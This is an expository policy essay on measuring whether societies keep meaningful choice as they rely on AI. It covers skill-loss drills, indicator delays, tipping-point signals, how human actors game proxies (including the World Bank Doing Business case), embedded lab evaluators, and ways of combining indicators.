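An office can also become less able to work without AI even if no one's skills fade. Suppose 48 of its 60 caseworkers learned the job before AI and can each settle 9 claims a day without it, while the 12 newer ones can each settle 4. Together they can settle 480 a day. If a tenth of the experienced group leaves each year and people trained only with AI replace them, the office can settle about 415 a day after three years and 380 after five.

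Many employers may also be cutting the supply of new staff. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (2026), Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fields most exposed to AI fell by roughly 16 percent relative to trend after ChatGPT's release, while older workers were unaffected. An employer that hires no juniors seems unaffected for years because its experienced staff are still there, but then it has nobody to promote. The figure measures employment, not the quality of training, which may be excellent for some of the remaining juniors.

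*The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulates a society that delegates a skill to AI for a decade, and finds that recovering the skill would take centuries of practice without AI. This is hard to believe for most skills, since experienced surgeons train new ones from scratch in a fraction of that time. Recovery would take much longer if the last teachers had retired, which is another reason to watch the oldest staff as closely as the youngest. The simulation also suggests that doing a fifth of tasks without AI would preserve much of the skill, but nobody has tested that figure in a workplace.

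Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, call the combined problem AI Lock-In, which they define as excessive reliance that erodes skills, reduces people's ability to function independently, and leaves society vulnerable when AI systems become unavailable or compromised. They argue that it is already emerging among individuals, in society and at the national level, and that a service disruption or geopolitical conflict could make it much worse. Their case relies on detailed scenarios, and experiments so far support the claim about individuals only in some settings. Lock-in at the national level does raise a problem that no single organisation can see, because an office that loses its AI can borrow caseworkers from the next city only if that city hasn't lost its AI at the same time.

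### A drill for one office

The letter from van de Sande and colleagues recommends measuring performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of work with the AI off. An unannounced drill does both. The unemployment office could run one as follows.

The office should set the pass mark in advance, based on the harm that failure would do. Suppose 420 of its 1,500 daily claims are urgent because they come from people with no other income, who can wait two days. Sixty caseworkers can cover the urgent claims if each settles 7 a day, which is 70 percent of the level before AI. The office passes if caseworkers, working normal hours, reach 7 a day by the third day and stay there until the tenth.

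The office randomly selects 30 of its 60 caseworkers, 24 from the older group and 6 from the newer one. They receive a random half of each day's urgent claims. If they average 8 claims a day, with a standard deviation of 2 between caseworkers, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 7.3 to 8.7 and the office clearly passes. With only 10 caseworkers, the interval would be 6.6 to 9.4 and the result would be inconclusive. The office should also publish the newer group's average, because the overall result could be good even if recruits can't do the job.

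Staff know that a drill will happen at some point in the year, but only the director and a few technicians know the date. During the drill, the chosen caseworkers lose every AI tool, including chatbots on their phones. A separate drill could block only the main supplier and let staff switch to an open-weight model, but that would test the supply of AI rather than people's ability to work without it.

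The drill should measure errors, because caseworkers can reach any processing target by approving everything. Reviewers should reassess 400 claims from the drill and 400 from before AI, without knowing which are which. That is enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 5 to 10 percent, though not from 5 to 6.

The other 30 caseworkers keep their AI during the drill and can settle 750 claims a day, so they could take over all the urgent claims at short notice. The office stops the drill if any urgent claim waits longer than two days.

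The drill would leave unsettled about 5,100 claims that the office would otherwise have finished, or 1.4 percent of a year's work. If work stays steady for all ten days, the drill will show only that endurance is at least ten days. It also can't show whether the old software could serve the whole office, so if the drill succeeds, the office should follow it with a single day with all 60 caseworkers off AI.

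A hospital couldn't do this in intensive care, but it could use simulated patients, as airlines use flight simulators, or start with work where a delay does little harm. An office that passes still couldn't offer normal service without AI, because its caseworkers, at 8 claims each, would fall about 1,000 claims further behind every day.

### Lost skills and pocket calculators

Most people do less arithmetic in their heads than their grandparents did, and hardly anyone minds. Losing the ability to write code or assess a claim may matter just as little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats this as a serious possibility and contrasts the thin evidence of deskilling from AI with a large body of contrary findings on earlier technologies.

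The comparison works when people have a reliable supply of the tool from several independent sources and can spot its errors. Calculators meet both conditions. Many companies make them, they work without a connection, and no manufacturer can switch off one it has already sold. If someone multiplies 19 by 21 and the display shows 3,990, they can tell that they mistyped something because the answer should be near 400. People could safely lose long multiplication because they kept the ability to estimate, which this check requires.

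| Skill that a tool replaces | Several independent sources? | Can people spot the errors? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental arithmetic | Yes | Usually, with a rough estimate |
| Finding polyps | Yes, several companies sell detection systems | Not when doctor and AI miss the same polyp |
| Writing complex software | Few at the frontier | Only people who can read and debug code |
| Assessing benefit claims | Often one contractor | Sometimes, if the claimant appeals |

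The software row is the most worrying. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, AI users fell furthest behind at finding errors, and that skill is the one that would make it safe to lose the others. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine with both calculators and autopilot. These are very different precedents, because aviation regulators tell pilots to keep flying by hand, while nobody schedules days without calculators.

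The objection is right that practising every skill would be wasteful. An organisation should focus on the few tasks that people can't go without for long, and on the ability to check the AI's work. Even then, a drill can look hard to justify if outages are the only concern. Suppose the unemployment office has a 2 percent chance each year of losing its AI for ten days. With no fallback, such an outage would leave 4,200 urgent claims unpaid, which averages out to 84 a year. If the fallback works only because staff practise it in an annual drill, preventing those missed payments means delaying 5,100 ordinary claims each year. The drill is then worthwhile only if missing an urgent claim is at least about 60 times as bad as delaying an ordinary one.

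But the office may also want to stop using its AI system for reasons of its own. The supplier might double the price, a court might find that the system treats some claimants unfairly, or voters might elect a council that wants people to make these decisions. If the office can cover its urgent claims without AI, it can refuse the new price or obey the court within days. Otherwise, it has to keep the system running while it looks for a replacement, which gives the supplier an advantage in negotiations.

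## Allow for the delay in each figure

The unemployment office's drill shows what its caseworkers could do during ten days of one year. If the director reads the result eight months later, some of those caseworkers will have left. Every other indicator is out of date too, for up to three reasons:

- The publication delay runs from an event to the first figure that includes it.
- The confirmation delay runs from that figure until there are enough later ones to tell a trend from noise.
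- The effect delay runs from a change in the indicator to a change in what people are able to do.

An indicator can help people prevent a loss only if

publication delay + confirmation delay + time to respond < time left before the change is hard to reverse

The time left is counted from when the change starts. It already includes the effect delay, so that delay doesn't appear on the left-hand side. There may be plenty of time left if an indicator moves years before anyone loses a choice, but there may be none if it moves only afterwards.

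In the earlier example, a statistic appears after 18 months and a regulator needs 12 months to act, but this leaves out the time needed to confirm a trend. If the regulator also needs two more annual figures to confirm the trend, the statistic is useful only for changes that take more than four and a half years to become irreversible.

### How fast totals and shares go stale

The world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. At that rate it grows by a factor of about 1.73 every six months, so a six-month-old total is about 58 percent of the current one. Epoch's total for the end of 2025, 20 million H100-equivalents, was 11 months old in early December 2026. If growth continued at the same rate, the true total had by then reached around 55 million, and Epoch's figure was only about 37 percent of it.

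Shares become outdated more slowly because the numerator and denominator grow together. The five largest owners' share rose by 8 points in seven quarters, or a little over a point per quarter. At that rate, a six-month-old share is off by about 2 points and an 11-month-old share by about 4.

Some shares move faster. In Epoch's illustration, two firms' share of the world's compute starts at 20 percent and grows by a third each year, so a year-old figure is always three-quarters of the current one. It is 5 points too low when the true share is 20 percent and 10 points too low when it is 40 percent, so the error grows as concentration gets worse.

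Suppose a government thinks the two firms' share will be hard to bring down once it passes 40 percent, which will take 29 months. The government waits 12 months for a second annual figure, which shows 27 percent. Publishing it takes another eight months, as it did for Epoch AI's estimates of who was using compute in December 2025, and passing a law takes 12 more. The total is 32 months, three months too late. If publication took only three months, the total would be 27 months, and the law would pass in time.

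But the government may not believe a single rise of 7 points, because estimates of compute are uncertain. The 90 percent range for OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, for example, ran from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. If the government waits for a third annual figure, the total is 39 months even with fast publication. Quarterly figures wouldn't help much, because the share would rise by only about 1.5 points between the first two.

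### The delays in five current sources

| Proxy | Source | Latest period covered | Publication delay | Age in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developers | OECD count of language-model developers | April 2026 | at most 7 months | 7 months |
| Compute ownership | Epoch AI data on chip owners | end of 2025 | 3 months | 11 months |
| State and democratic capacity | V-Dem's annual report | calendar year 2025 | 2 to 14 months | 11 to 23 months |
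| Delegation | Census Bureau survey of firms | two weeks to 1 November 2026 | at most 1 month | 1 month |
| Fallback capacity | Polish colonoscopy study | early 2022 | about 3 years | nearly 5 years |

The most recent source doesn't measure delegation directly, and the oldest is a single study that nobody repeats on a schedule. V-Dem's delay is a range because its March 2026 report covered all of 2025. The delay was 14 months for an event in January and two months for one in December.

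A count can also stay accurate while the list behind it goes out of date. Some of the eight developers on the OECD's economic frontier in April may have dropped off by December, even if there are still eight.

For compute, the delay between a chip's sale and its use partly offsets the delay in publishing sales figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, so the chips start running weeks or months later. A December sales total published in April is therefore a fairly timely estimate of how many chips are running in April.

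### Slow changes take the longest to confirm

V-Dem's list of countries that are becoming less democratic shows how long confirmation can take. As Nord and colleagues explain, a country joins the list when annual falls in its electoral democracy index add up to more than 0.1. A country that loses 0.02 a year therefore takes more than five years to qualify, though a loss of 0.12 in one year is enough on its own. The 2026 report identified ten new cases and dates the start of Croatia's decline to 2012 and Cambodia's to 2015, so both had been declining for about a decade before they joined the list. The world average peaked in 2012, but its fall since then has been statistically significant only since 2020.

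Late confirmation can also make the latest years look better than they were. V-Dem counts 50 countries in decline in 2021 and 44 in 2025, but when a country qualifies, V-Dem also adds it to the counts for earlier years. The 2021 count has already risen this way, and the 2025 count may too. V-Dem also recalculates its whole dataset every year, so a fair comparison requires keeping the figures from each edition and comparing first estimates with first estimates.

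V-Dem partly makes up for this with a watchlist of countries close to the threshold. Four of the ten new cases were on the previous year's list. A lower threshold would give earlier warnings but more false ones. *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems* measured a similar trade-off in simulated cod populations. When a signal had to last at least two years, false signals appeared in only 7 percent of simulations without a recovery, but true signals came later.

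### Experienced staff hide the loss of skill

Suppose people in a profession work for 30 years, so a thirtieth of them retire each year. Their replacements train only with AI and, without it, reach 40 percent of the veterans' level. The profession's average skill without AI then falls by 2 percentage points a year. After five years it is still 90 percent of the veterans' level, and a manager could easily blame the drop on a bad test.

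If the manager waits until the average reaches 80 percent, ten years will have passed. Suppose retraining takes six years and needs at least half the veterans as teachers. Half will have retired by year 15, so the manager starts a year too late. A separate test for recruits would have shown the 40 percent in the first year.

Real professions are rarely spread so evenly by age. If most of the veterans joined in the same hiring boom, the average might change little for years and then fall sharply when they retire.

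### Leading measures and their false alarms

A leading measure changes before people lose a choice, and a lagging measure changes afterwards. Most of the proxies have both.

| Proxy | Leading measure | Lagging measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | Signed contracts for future capacity | Share of running chips that each developer uses |
| State and democratic capacity | Labour taxes as a share of revenue | Democracy score |
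| Delegation | Rule changes that remove human review | Share of decisions that AI settles |
| Fallback capacity | Entry-level hiring | Average performance of all staff without AI |

Compute contracts can give years of warning. In April 2026, Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google, which will add capacity over several years. But suppliers can deliver late, and a buyer that runs short of money may try to renegotiate. Air Street Press's *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) divides Nvidia chips into deployed, installing and announced. If the index uses the same categories for several years, readers can see how much of the announced capacity companies build, and discount new announcements accordingly.

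Rule changes also have the advantage of needing almost no confirmation. When Anthropic made automatic approval the default in Claude Code, anyone could date the change to 14 August. But a rule that removes human review makes little difference if the reviewers had already stopped reading the files. Entry-level hiring is harder to interpret because employers also cut it in recessions, so analysts should compare jobs AI can do with jobs it can't.

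A regulator that acts on a leading measure will respond to some false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 hospitals are on course to lose the ability to work without AI. Junior hiring falls at eight of them, and also at 18 of the other 90 for unrelated reasons. If the regulator responds to every fall, it responds 26 times, including 18 false alarms. If each response costs $1 million and always works, the regulator spends $26 million to prevent eight losses, or $3.25 million per loss. That is worthwhile if rebuilding the lost capacity would cost more than that per hospital. If each response cost $10 million, rebuilding would have to cost more than $32.5 million per hospital.

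Leading measures should therefore trigger small steps that are easy to undo, such as paying for a few trainees or postponing a rule change by six months. Larger steps, such as forcing a company to sell data centres, should usually wait for confirmation, unless the loss would be nearly impossible to reverse and confirmation might come too late. The OECD describes the same dilemma in competition policy, where early action may hamper innovation but late action may let concentration become entrenched.

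Flood planners already set such triggers in advance. *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise, hazards and impacts* describes plans that specify what to monitor and which signals should lead to action. The Dutch Delta Programme, for example, monitors projections of sea-level rise and how often storm surge barriers have to close. A government could do the same for AI by writing down in advance what it will do if junior hiring falls by a fifth.

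### Warning signs from the study of tipping points

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for a warning sign of tipping points that works without a detailed model of the system. Their main candidate is critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small shocks as it nears some kinds of tipping point. Suppose each week's deviation from normal is *a* times the previous week's, plus fresh noise. Half of a shock is gone after one week when *a* is 0.5, but only after between six and seven weeks when *a* is 0.9. The variance of the deviations is the variance of the noise divided by (1 − a²), so it rises from 1.3 to 5.3 times the variance of the noise. If both the variance and the correlation between successive weeks are rising, the system may therefore be approaching a tipping point.

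Published results may overstate how well early warning signals work. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 229 papers that applied these signals to real data. Of those papers, 67.8 percent reported success and 3.4 percent reported failure, with no failures reported in the social sciences. But most of the studies looked back at tipping points that researchers already knew about, and journals tend to favour positive results.

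Tests that include systems that didn't tip are less encouraging. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) compared five honeybee colonies that collapsed with five that survived. Given one colony of each kind, a rising trend in the variance of daily temperature would identify the collapsing one 32 percent of the time, worse than a coin flip. A falling average temperature did better, at 57 percent, or 66 percent with readings every 20 minutes. Ten hives are too few to settle much, but simulations gave similar results. The signals took about 1,600 days to become significant, and a year of data showed nothing reliable.

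*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* found that variability in financial markets rose before every known crash, but also rose strongly seven times without a crash following.

*Turning back from the brink* (Biggs, Carpenter and Brock, 2009) found that large increases in indicators of a shift occur only once the shift has begun, often too late for managers to prevent it. The paper recommends defining critical levels for an indicator instead of looking for changes in it.

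For most of the five proxies, the data series are far too short for this method. The ownership series showing the five companies' rising share has only eight quarterly figures, so the 95 percent margin of error on the correlation between successive figures is about 0.7 either way, on a scale from −1 to 1. The method also assumes that pressure on the system builds slowly compared with its everyday fluctuations, which is doubtful when the world's compute triples in a year. People could also lose choices steadily, without a tipping point.

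Dakos and colleagues note that the most direct way to detect slowing down is to time how long a system takes to recover from a shock, but that well-defined shocks are rare in the real world. An organisation can create one by holding a drill. If caseworkers took one day to reach the required level without AI in the first annual drill, two in the next and four in the third, the director would have good reason to worry, even though they reached it every time. That conclusion doesn't require a theory of tipping points or hundreds of observations.

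Good news from such a test can encourage people to take more risks. In *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?*, Diekert, Heyen and colleagues modelled a decision-maker who receives a warning when an indicator passes a trigger value. The warning system gives them better information, but they may take more risks when no warning comes. A director whose staff recover in one day in each year's test might conclude that it is safe to let more experienced caseworkers go.

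## Make the figures hard to game

The unemployment office's director could misread an honest drill result. If her budget depends on the result, she also has a reason to make it look better than it is. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. This problem, known as Goodhart's law, can affect any indicator that somebody acts on.

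### Four ways a proxy and its goal come apart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing for a measure can fail. Only the adversarial one requires someone whose goal differs from that of the person using the measure.

- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest. Suppose offices average 70 percent of their old output in drills, and luck varies as much as true ability. An office that scores 90 has a true level of about 80, because on average half of its lead is luck.
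- Extremal: a relationship that holds in the usual range fails outside it. A lower HHI for compute normally gives a developer more suppliers to choose from. But if 5,000 owners shared the world's 20 million H100-equivalents equally, the HHI would be 2 and no owner would have enough chips for a frontier training run.
- Causal: acting on the measure breaks its link to the goal. Suppose offices that delegate little to AI tend to have many experienced caseworkers, who are good at catching errors. If a ministry caps delegation everywhere, offices without such staff will give the claims to overworked beginners. They obey the cap honestly, but nobody gains much real control.
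- Adversarial: someone exploits the measure. A ruling party that knows an index counts the parties on the ballot can secretly set up two more.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional kind as the easiest to correct for, since a statistician can discount high scores in advance. The discount works well when errors follow a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if huge errors are common enough compared with huge true differences, a higher score among the top scorers can mean a worse result. Deliberate manipulation can easily produce such huge errors, because someone who invents a figure can make it as large as they like.

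A measure that misleads by accident needs a different remedy from one that someone manipulates. If an office's figures look good by luck, an auditor will find nothing wrong there, and punishing the office would be unfair. A better measure would help in that case, but it wouldn't stop a cheating office for long.

### How the World Bank altered its own ranking

Doing Business was a World Bank report that ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. After staff reported irregularities in 2020, the Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) found improper changes to the data of four countries.

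The first was China. In October 2017 the Bank was asking its member countries for more capital, and Chinese officials had complained for months about China's rank of 78th. The finished draft put China 85th, because similar countries had improved more. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked staff to try adding Hong Kong's data, which would have lifted China to 70th. The chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled that out for political reasons. Staff then considered counting only the higher-scoring of Beijing and Shanghai, but applying the same rule to other countries would have lifted them too.

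Finally, a few managers looked for data points open to some "reasonable question" that would do the "least damage" if changed. They altered three, on starting a business, legal rights in lending, and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly a point, which moved it up seven places, back to 78th.

The investigators found that Georgieva and an adviser, Simeon Djankov, had pressured staff to make these changes. Georgieva, who went on to lead the International Monetary Fund, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role (*World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*). Djankov denied revising the report. The investigators found no proof that Kim had ordered improper changes, and they did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct.

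The other changes were to the 2020 edition. Jordan was at the top of the draft list of most improved countries, ahead of Saudi Arabia. Djankov, by then a director at the Bank, told staff to find a way to move Jordan down. They checked Jordan's data and found it correct, so they raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. One of the changes to Saudi Arabia's data was to the time companies needed to comply with a new tax. Staff made a matching change for the United Arab Emirates, which had a similar tax, but its rank stayed the same. Djankov also had them withhold credit for three reforms in Azerbaijan, which lowered its score by nearly two points and took it off the list. He said he suspected its government of influencing the people who supplied the data.

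Saudi Arabia was also paying the Bank for advice, some of it on the things the ranking measured. Machen and colleagues thought a top place would have helped show that the advice worked. Most staff they interviewed feared retaliation from Djankov, and the team had few written rules an employee could cite when refusing an order.

The Bank ended the report on 16 September 2021, the day it released the investigation. The Bank began its statement, World Bank (2021), by stressing that trust in its research was vital.

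The publisher's own staff altered the figures, rather than the countries it ranked. They chose changes they could defend one at a time, so an outside expert who examined any single data point might have accepted it. Because many countries had similar scores, a change of less than one point could move a country seven places. An index of AI developers or countries would be just as easy to manipulate if it published ranks without margins of error.

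### What satellites reveal about reported growth

Governments can also falsify figures before anyone compiles them. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compared countries' reported economic growth with growth in their night-time lights, which satellites record and governments can hardly fake. The data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a Becker Friedman Institute summary. For the same growth in lights, autocracies reported more economic growth than democracies did.

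Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so they report true growth of 2 percent as 2.7 percent. At those rates, an economy that grew by 52 percent over 21 years would appear to have grown by 75 percent.

The gap remains after accounting for many differences between countries, and it is wider where governments have more reason to exaggerate. This makes it less likely that autocracies simply have economies that produce less light for each dollar of growth. The estimate is an average, so it can't show whether any particular government exaggerated. Democracies may exaggerate too. Chan and co-authors found that when democracies overstated growth by 1 percent, voting intentions for the incumbent rose by about 0.5 percent.

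Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy that autocracies inflate public investment and government consumption but avoid inflating figures that outsiders can check, such as international trade. AI indicators also vary in how easily outsiders can check them. A company that buys chips leaves records with the seller and often with customs, but usually nobody outside the company can check how many decisions it delegates to AI. Figures that outsiders can't check deserve much more suspicion.

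### The cheapest way to move each proxy

**Developers.** A company can split off part of its lab as a nominally separate developer. If the largest of four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent becomes two firms with 20 percent each, the HHI drops from 3,000 to 2,200 and the effective number rises from 3.3 to 4.5. Yet the parent could still keep a non-voting stake, supply all the chips and license the same model to both halves. Whoever keeps the count should ask whether the new firm could train its next model if the parent cut it off, and test whether the two firms' models make the same mistakes.

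**Compute.** An owner can sell chips and lease them back. Suppose the largest owner in the earlier table, with 25 percent of the world's compute, sold half of it to ten investment funds and leased it back for the life of the chips. The ownership HHI would fall from about 1,265 to 810, but the company would still decide what ran on the chips it sold. A company might do this just to raise cash, so the figure can mislead even if nobody meant to game it.

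A government can keep its strongest opponent off the ballot, then hold the election on time and count every vote correctly. An index that covered only the voting and counting would give it a perfect score. V-Dem's formula is harder to game. If a country scored 0.9 on all five components of the electoral index and experts then cut freedom of association to 0.5, the index would fall from 0.75 to 0.56. But the score falls only if the experts notice the restriction, and although they would notice a ban on a party, they might miss tax inspections that scared off its donors.

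**Delegation.** In the benefits office where AI settles 950 of 1,000 weekly decisions alone, the manager could ask a clerk to approve each refund with a click. AI would then count as only recommending those refunds on the five-degree scale, and the delegated share by count would halve from 95 to 47.5 percent. At five seconds each, the clerk could approve all 950 in about 80 minutes a week. A regulator could require a minimum time per file, but the clerk could leave a file open without reading it. A good catch rate on planted errors is much harder to fake.

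**Fallback capacity.** If an office knows the date of a drill, it can cancel leave, clear urgent claims beforehand and spend two weeks practising. The result shows how well the office does with two weeks' notice, which a real outage wouldn't give. Practising partly games the drill, but it also builds the skill the drill is supposed to measure. A second, unannounced drill six months later would show how much of that skill had lasted.

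### When AI companies supply the data

Much of the evidence on delegation comes from Anthropic's logs, and Google is the only source for the share of its code written by AI. A company can choose which figures to release and stop publishing them when they become embarrassing.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in the previous edition to 40.69, but the researchers designed new indicators for 2025, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. They approached 23 companies, of which only seven prepared reports, and wrote reports for six more themselves. IBM scored 95 and the other 12 companies averaged about 36, which is better evidence of a problem than the fall in the average.

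Outside evaluators can see some of what companies don't publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside OpenAI.

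The terms in the table come mainly from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator | What its staff may see | What it may publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Internal tools and non-public data, much as an employee would | Its conclusions, with no company veto, but Anthropic can redact non-public information |
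| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information if OpenAI asks |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests | Results on released models only, with redactions if OpenAI asks |

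Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In early December, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Still, the terms are better than in June, when METR (2026) needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

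The arrangement at Anthropic has already produced results that the company might not have chosen to publish. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

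METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could speed up other developers. Without that evidence, readers can't repeat METR's analysis and have to trust its judgement.

None of these assessments was designed to track the five proxies, but evaluators with this kind of access could. They could report each quarter, for example, how much of a lab's compute its largest supplier could withdraw, or what share of changes to its code no person had read. A range would be enough if the exact number were confidential. A six-week pilot is too short to show a trend. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports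 at least quarterly.

### What each defence costs

Random audits deter cheating if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose a bank saves $200,000 a year with token sign-offs, and auditors visit one bank in ten each year and catch every cheat they visit. The fine would have to exceed $2 million. A frontier developer might gain billions by hiding something, and no realistic fine would deter it at those odds, but there are few enough of these developers that auditors could visit them all every year. For lenders, the mortgage sample described earlier would cost about $530,000. Audits can't stop manoeuvres that break no rule, such as a chip leaseback.

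Unannounced tests are more disruptive than expensive, since even a ten-day drill at one unemployment office would delay thousands of claims. They fail if the date leaks, or if an office keeps its staff in practice on the tested tasks while their other skills fade. Planted errors are cheaper and less disruptive, so an agency could use them all year.

Publishing several measures for each proxy helps only if no single trick can move them all. If a company sells assets and leases them back, its share of ownership falls but its share of use doesn't, so publishing both shares exposes the trick. But a spin-off improves both the developer count and the HHI, so publishing that pair adds almost no protection. More measures also mean more false alarms. If each of five independent measures has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one is 23 percent. Manheim (2020) warns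 in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that some forms of distortion are unavoidable because of the nature of metrics.

Publishing raw data lets outsiders check the publisher's calculations, and Machen and colleagues recommended that the Bank consider it. Election results are easy to publish, but loan files must first be made anonymous, and AI companies will resist publishing data that would help their rivals. Raw data wouldn't necessarily have exposed the changes to China's score, because managers altered the underlying tables before publication and the final figures were consistent with the altered tables. A public log of every change after the first complete draft would have exposed them. Machen and colleagues also suggested not sharing rankings outside the team until the report was final, which takes almost no effort and would have kept Kim's aides from learning that China was about to drop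 to 85th.

To be independent of the companies they assess, evaluators need another source of money. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies provide access and computing credits. A government could fund such work through a levy on developers, with a budget fixed for several years so that nobody could cut it after an unfavorable report. Evaluators would still depend on companies for access, and an evaluator that fears losing access may soften its findings. A law that guaranteed access would remove most of that fear. Staff would also need written rules and a safe way to report improper orders, because pressure can come from their own managers, as it did at the World Bank.

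## Decide whether to combine the indicators

The five indicators can disagree even when nobody games them. For example, a country might gain several AI suppliers in the same year that its civil servants lose the ability to work without AI. To show whether people have more or less choice than before, a publisher can combine all five figures into one score, called a composite index, or print them side by side on a dashboard and let readers judge.

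The standard guide to combining indicators is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It describes a dispute between aggregators and non-aggregators but doesn't try to settle it. Aggregators think that a single number can capture something real and that it attracts the attention of journalists and politicians. Non-aggregators would stop once they had a good set of separate indicators, because they consider any weighting arbitrary.

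The best example in favor of combining indicators is the Human Development Index (HDI), which combines health, education and income and has been published by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) since 1990. Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), in *Measuring Wellbeing*, point out that people search online for the report containing the HDI far more often than for the World Bank's rival report. They worked for UNDP, but few people would dispute that the HDI is famous. Separate figures for life expectancy and school enrolment would probably have attracted much less interest.

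### Turning five figures into scores

The handbook's ten steps begin with a framework, because "What is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". It warns against mixing inputs with outputs, as an innovation index does if it adds research spending to the number of new products. The five proxies are at least as mixed. Chips are a resource, the delegated share describes what people do now, and fallback capacity is what they could do if they had to. Anyone adding them up should first explain how they work together to give people choices.

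The OECD later used the same steps to build an index of fiscal advocacy. It had an agreed concept, the same survey questions in every country, and an expert group that advised on the variables and weights. Retained choice doesn't yet have any of these.

The next relevant step is rescaling, since nobody can average a number of companies with a percentage. A common method, called min-max, gives each indicator a score from 0 to 1:

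Score = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

The choice of bounds can affect a score more than the data does. The effective number of owners of the world's AI compute was about 7.9 at the end of 2025. If the scale runs from 1 owner to 10, the score is 0.77. If it runs from 1 to 50, the score is 0.14. Rescaling the HHI instead, with 10,000 as the worst value and 0 as the best, gives 0.87 for the same owners.

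Ranking countries avoids the need to choose bounds but hides any loss that all countries share. If every country lost half its fallback capacity, neither their ranks nor their z-scores (each country's distance from the average, in standard deviations) would change. An index meant to detect a worldwide loss of choice therefore needs fixed bounds, preferably meaningful ones. For fallback capacity, a score of 1 could mean that an organisation meets the pass mark in its drill.

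### Two worlds and three ways to average them

Suppose someone has solved these problems, and every score runs from 0 (least choice) to 1 (most). World A has many independent developers, widely spread compute and a capable, democratic state. People there make most of the decisions but rely on AI to carry them out, and almost nobody could do the work by hand. World A scores 0.8 on four indicators and 0.1 on fallback capacity. World B scores 0.6 on all five.

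| Method | World A | World B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean: add the scores and divide by five | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean: multiply the scores and take the fifth root | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Minimum: take the lowest score | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The methods give different results because they differ in whether they let plentiful developers make up for people who can no longer work without AI. The arithmetic mean always allows this at a fixed rate, so a gain of 0.1 in developers cancels a loss of 0.1 in fallback capacity, however little fallback capacity is left. Even if World A had zero fallback capacity, it would score 0.64, still higher than World B.

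With the geometric mean, additional developers can make up for some of the lost fallback capacity, but the number needed grows as that capacity shrinks. World A would overtake World B if World A's fallback score rose to just above 0.19. With the minimum, higher scores on the other indicators can't make up for the weakest one.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing can replace less of another. Klugman and Kovacevic explain that the elasticity is infinite for the arithmetic mean, 1 for the geometric mean and 0 for the minimum. Other averages cover all the values in between, and Worlds A and B tie under the one with an elasticity of about 1.8.

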